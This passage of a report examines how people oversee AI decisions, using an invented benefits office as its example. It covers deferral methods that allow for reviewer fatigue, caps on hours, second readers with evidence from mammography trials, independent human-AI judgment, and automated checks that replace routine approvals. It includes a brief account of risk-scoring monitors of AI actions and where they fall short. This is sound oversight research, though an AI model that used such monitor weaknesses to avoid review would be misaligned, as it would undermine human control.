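The method raised accuracy on small photos by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over ordinary learning to defer, using simulated experts based on the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Mou and colleagues then replayed the annotators' actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be due to chance. The replay is a better test because real people find some photos harder than others. The method also helped with chest X-rays and abusive tweets, but the experts in those tests were simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the experts' decline in the X-ray test so that they could tell the methods apart.

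Feedback on whether the person had been right added little. When her accuracy followed the pattern seen in training, withholding this feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain came from learning when she usually gets worse. Feedback mattered more when her accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points for the photo annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply.

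FALCON would be easier for an office to run, because the office can count cases but seldom finds out the same day whether a caseworker was right. Mou and colleagues tested feedback delays of ten cases, not weeks. They also point out that software can't detect a caseworker's recovery once it stops sending her cases, and suggest sending her one occasionally. With either method, a wrong estimate of a caseworker's fatigue would leave more cases to the AI unchecked. When a caseworker tires, an office can also pass the claim to a rested colleague or leave it until the morning.

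### Breaks, rotation and caps

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They draw on earlier research but did not test these measures on people who review AI.

The case for limiting hours comes mainly from radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. About 2% of their reports from the last two hours contained a major discrepancy with the final reading, compared with 1% of those from earlier in the shift. A second study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more major discrepancies in longer shifts, later in shifts, and at higher volumes. Neither study tested a limit on hours, and urgent or unusual cases may be more common late in a shift. Still, a cap on very long days has more support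 than most of the alternatives.

Frequent short breaks could do harm, because the English mammogram readers raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* quotes the researchers as suggesting that batches of up to 60 cases are "likely to be beneficial". A caseworker who stops after every ten claims might similarly raise more false alarms each time she restarts.

A cap should also allow for difficulty. Twenty foreign-income claims may take longer than 40 ordinary ones, and a caseworker with a quota of claims has a reason to choose the easy ones. Naito proposes estimating the load from features a computer can count, such as the number of pages and cited references in a patent application. Applications above the cap would wait. That may be acceptable for patents, but people who need a benefit to pay rent can't wait long, so the office would need extra staff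 for busy weeks.

Rotation makes the most sense as a remedy for habituation, which builds up over months of similar claims and isn't undone by a night's rest. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also maintain their skill at deciding claims themselves. But if the office rotated its specialists in foreign payslips away from those claims, it could lose more from their replacements' inexperience than it gained in attention. The office could test this by randomly assigning caseworkers to the old or new schedule and comparing how many seeded errors each group catches.

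### A second reader, and the order of reading

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one. If a second caseworker in the invented office independently reviewed every claim and caught errors at the same rates as the first (30% for foreign-income claims and 60% for others), the two would catch 573 of the 800 errors instead of 390. But if one person's objection were enough to change a result, wrong overrides would also rise, from 210 to about 415. The office would do twice as much review work to correct 183 more decisions, and it would wrongly change about 205 more.

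It could avoid most of this damage by asking a third person to settle disagreements, which would arise in about 780 of the 10,000 claims. In English breast screening, 13 of 46 centres sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

If both readers tire, they may miss the same cases late in a batch. The CO-OPS trial, which supplied the English data described earlier, tested a simple remedy. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explain that both readers normally read each batch of mammograms, from 30 to 50 women, in the same order. If the second reader started from the other end, at least one reader would be more likely to be fresh for each woman's images. The researchers expected this change to lead to more disagreements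 between readers and more detected cancers.

A computer randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so they couldn't tell which group a batch belonged to. The trial was large enough to detect an increase from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per thousand women. Health Imaging reports group sizes of 596,642 for opposite orders and 597,505 for the same order.

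*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, JAMA) found that changing the order of second readings made no difference to the rates of recall, disagreement or cancer detection. HealthManagement (2016) reports that readers recalled 4.14% of women with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order, and disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48%.

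The likely reason is that detection did not fall as readers worked through a batch, so there was almost nothing to correct. Having the two readers work in opposite orders might still help where detection does fall. Most centres also let the second reader see the first reader's decision, and a second reader who defers to the first gains little from a different order. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* adds that the findings apply only to programmes with two readers. The trial gives an office good reason to check for a decline before adopting a remedy, and it is a useful model for testing whether a remedy works.

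### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The second reader could also be the AI, if the person decides first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI. If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

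$$pq + p^2(1-q) + (1-p)\,q\,p$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined result is right 82.6% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone. This figure would be lower if people and the AI made some of the same errors.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They combined answers people gave without help and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. Combining the unaided answers was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall.

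Adding an independent second person helped because people tend to stick to their own answers. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, those who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

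The method was therefore about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. In the invented office, the AI is wrong on 270 out of 400 foreign-income claims with yearly figures. If the same differences applied to these claims, the method would lower accuracy on them by about five points. An office that adopted the method could therefore raise its overall accuracy while making a known systematic error worse.

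It also takes more labour. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. At six minutes per judgment, the office's 400 weekly claims would take 49 to 60 hours instead of 40. Part of the gain may come from using more people. If the office has only a few very good caseworkers, it makes sense to have them settle the disagreements, since accuracy rose considerably when the second person was a strong performer. The office should also re-review some claims on which the person and the AI agreed, because otherwise nobody will look for errors they share.

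Mitchell and colleagues suggest a simpler version in which the reviewer records her own answer, then sees the AI's and makes the final decision. This should stop the AI's answer from influencing her first judgment, and it leaves a record of what she would have decided alone. Judging from the 34% figure, one drawback is that people may reject good advice once they have an answer of their own. She also has to work out every payment from scratch, so an office short of time might ask for this only on a random sample of claims and on types of claim where the AI often errs.

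### Automated checks in place of routine approvals

If people approve nearly everything, an office might replace some of those approvals with software, as Anthropic did with the coding agent described earlier. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks where no judgment is needed. In the benefits office, a program could reliably confirm that the payment follows from the recorded income, or that the name on the tax record matches the claim.

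A check can only find errors that show up in the information it uses. If the program recalculates the payment from the income figure that the AI extracted, it will miss every case where the AI read a yearly salary as monthly. To catch those errors, it would have to compare the figure with an independent source, such as a tax return.

Naito argues that an AI that checks other AI must itself be verified, and that a person who signs off on an unverified checker approves work that nobody has reviewed. Turan's risk-scoring software, applied to 125 difficult actions, could avoid letting any dangerous action through only by escalating practically all the safe ones too. A stronger model could safely clear only a few. Routine claims should be much easier to clear automatically, but the office would have to measure that.

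The office therefore has to audit the check as well as the AI. Suppose the check clears 250 of the 400 weekly claims and caseworkers review the other 150, which takes 15 hours. The office could use five of the hours saved to do blind re-reviews of 50 cleared claims each week. If all 50 are right in the first week, the error rate among cleared claims could still be almost 6%. If all 600 are right after 12 weeks, the error rate is probably below 0.5%.

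A random sample of cleared claims could easily miss a rare type of error, so the office should sample foreign-income claims and other known weak spots separately. It should also re-review some of the claims that the check stopped, since needless stops use up the time the check was supposed to save. The office should do a new round of re-reviews after any change to the check or the AI, because the two may start making the same mistakes.

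The caseworkers will now see mostly difficult claims, so their acceptance rate may drop and their reviews may take longer even if they work as before. The office should start a new baseline instead of comparing these figures with the old ones.

EU law limits how far an office can change human review. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the outputs, override or disregard them, and stay alert to automation bias. They note that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision. An office that has a person approve every decision could still fall short if that person has no time to read the files. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's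 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
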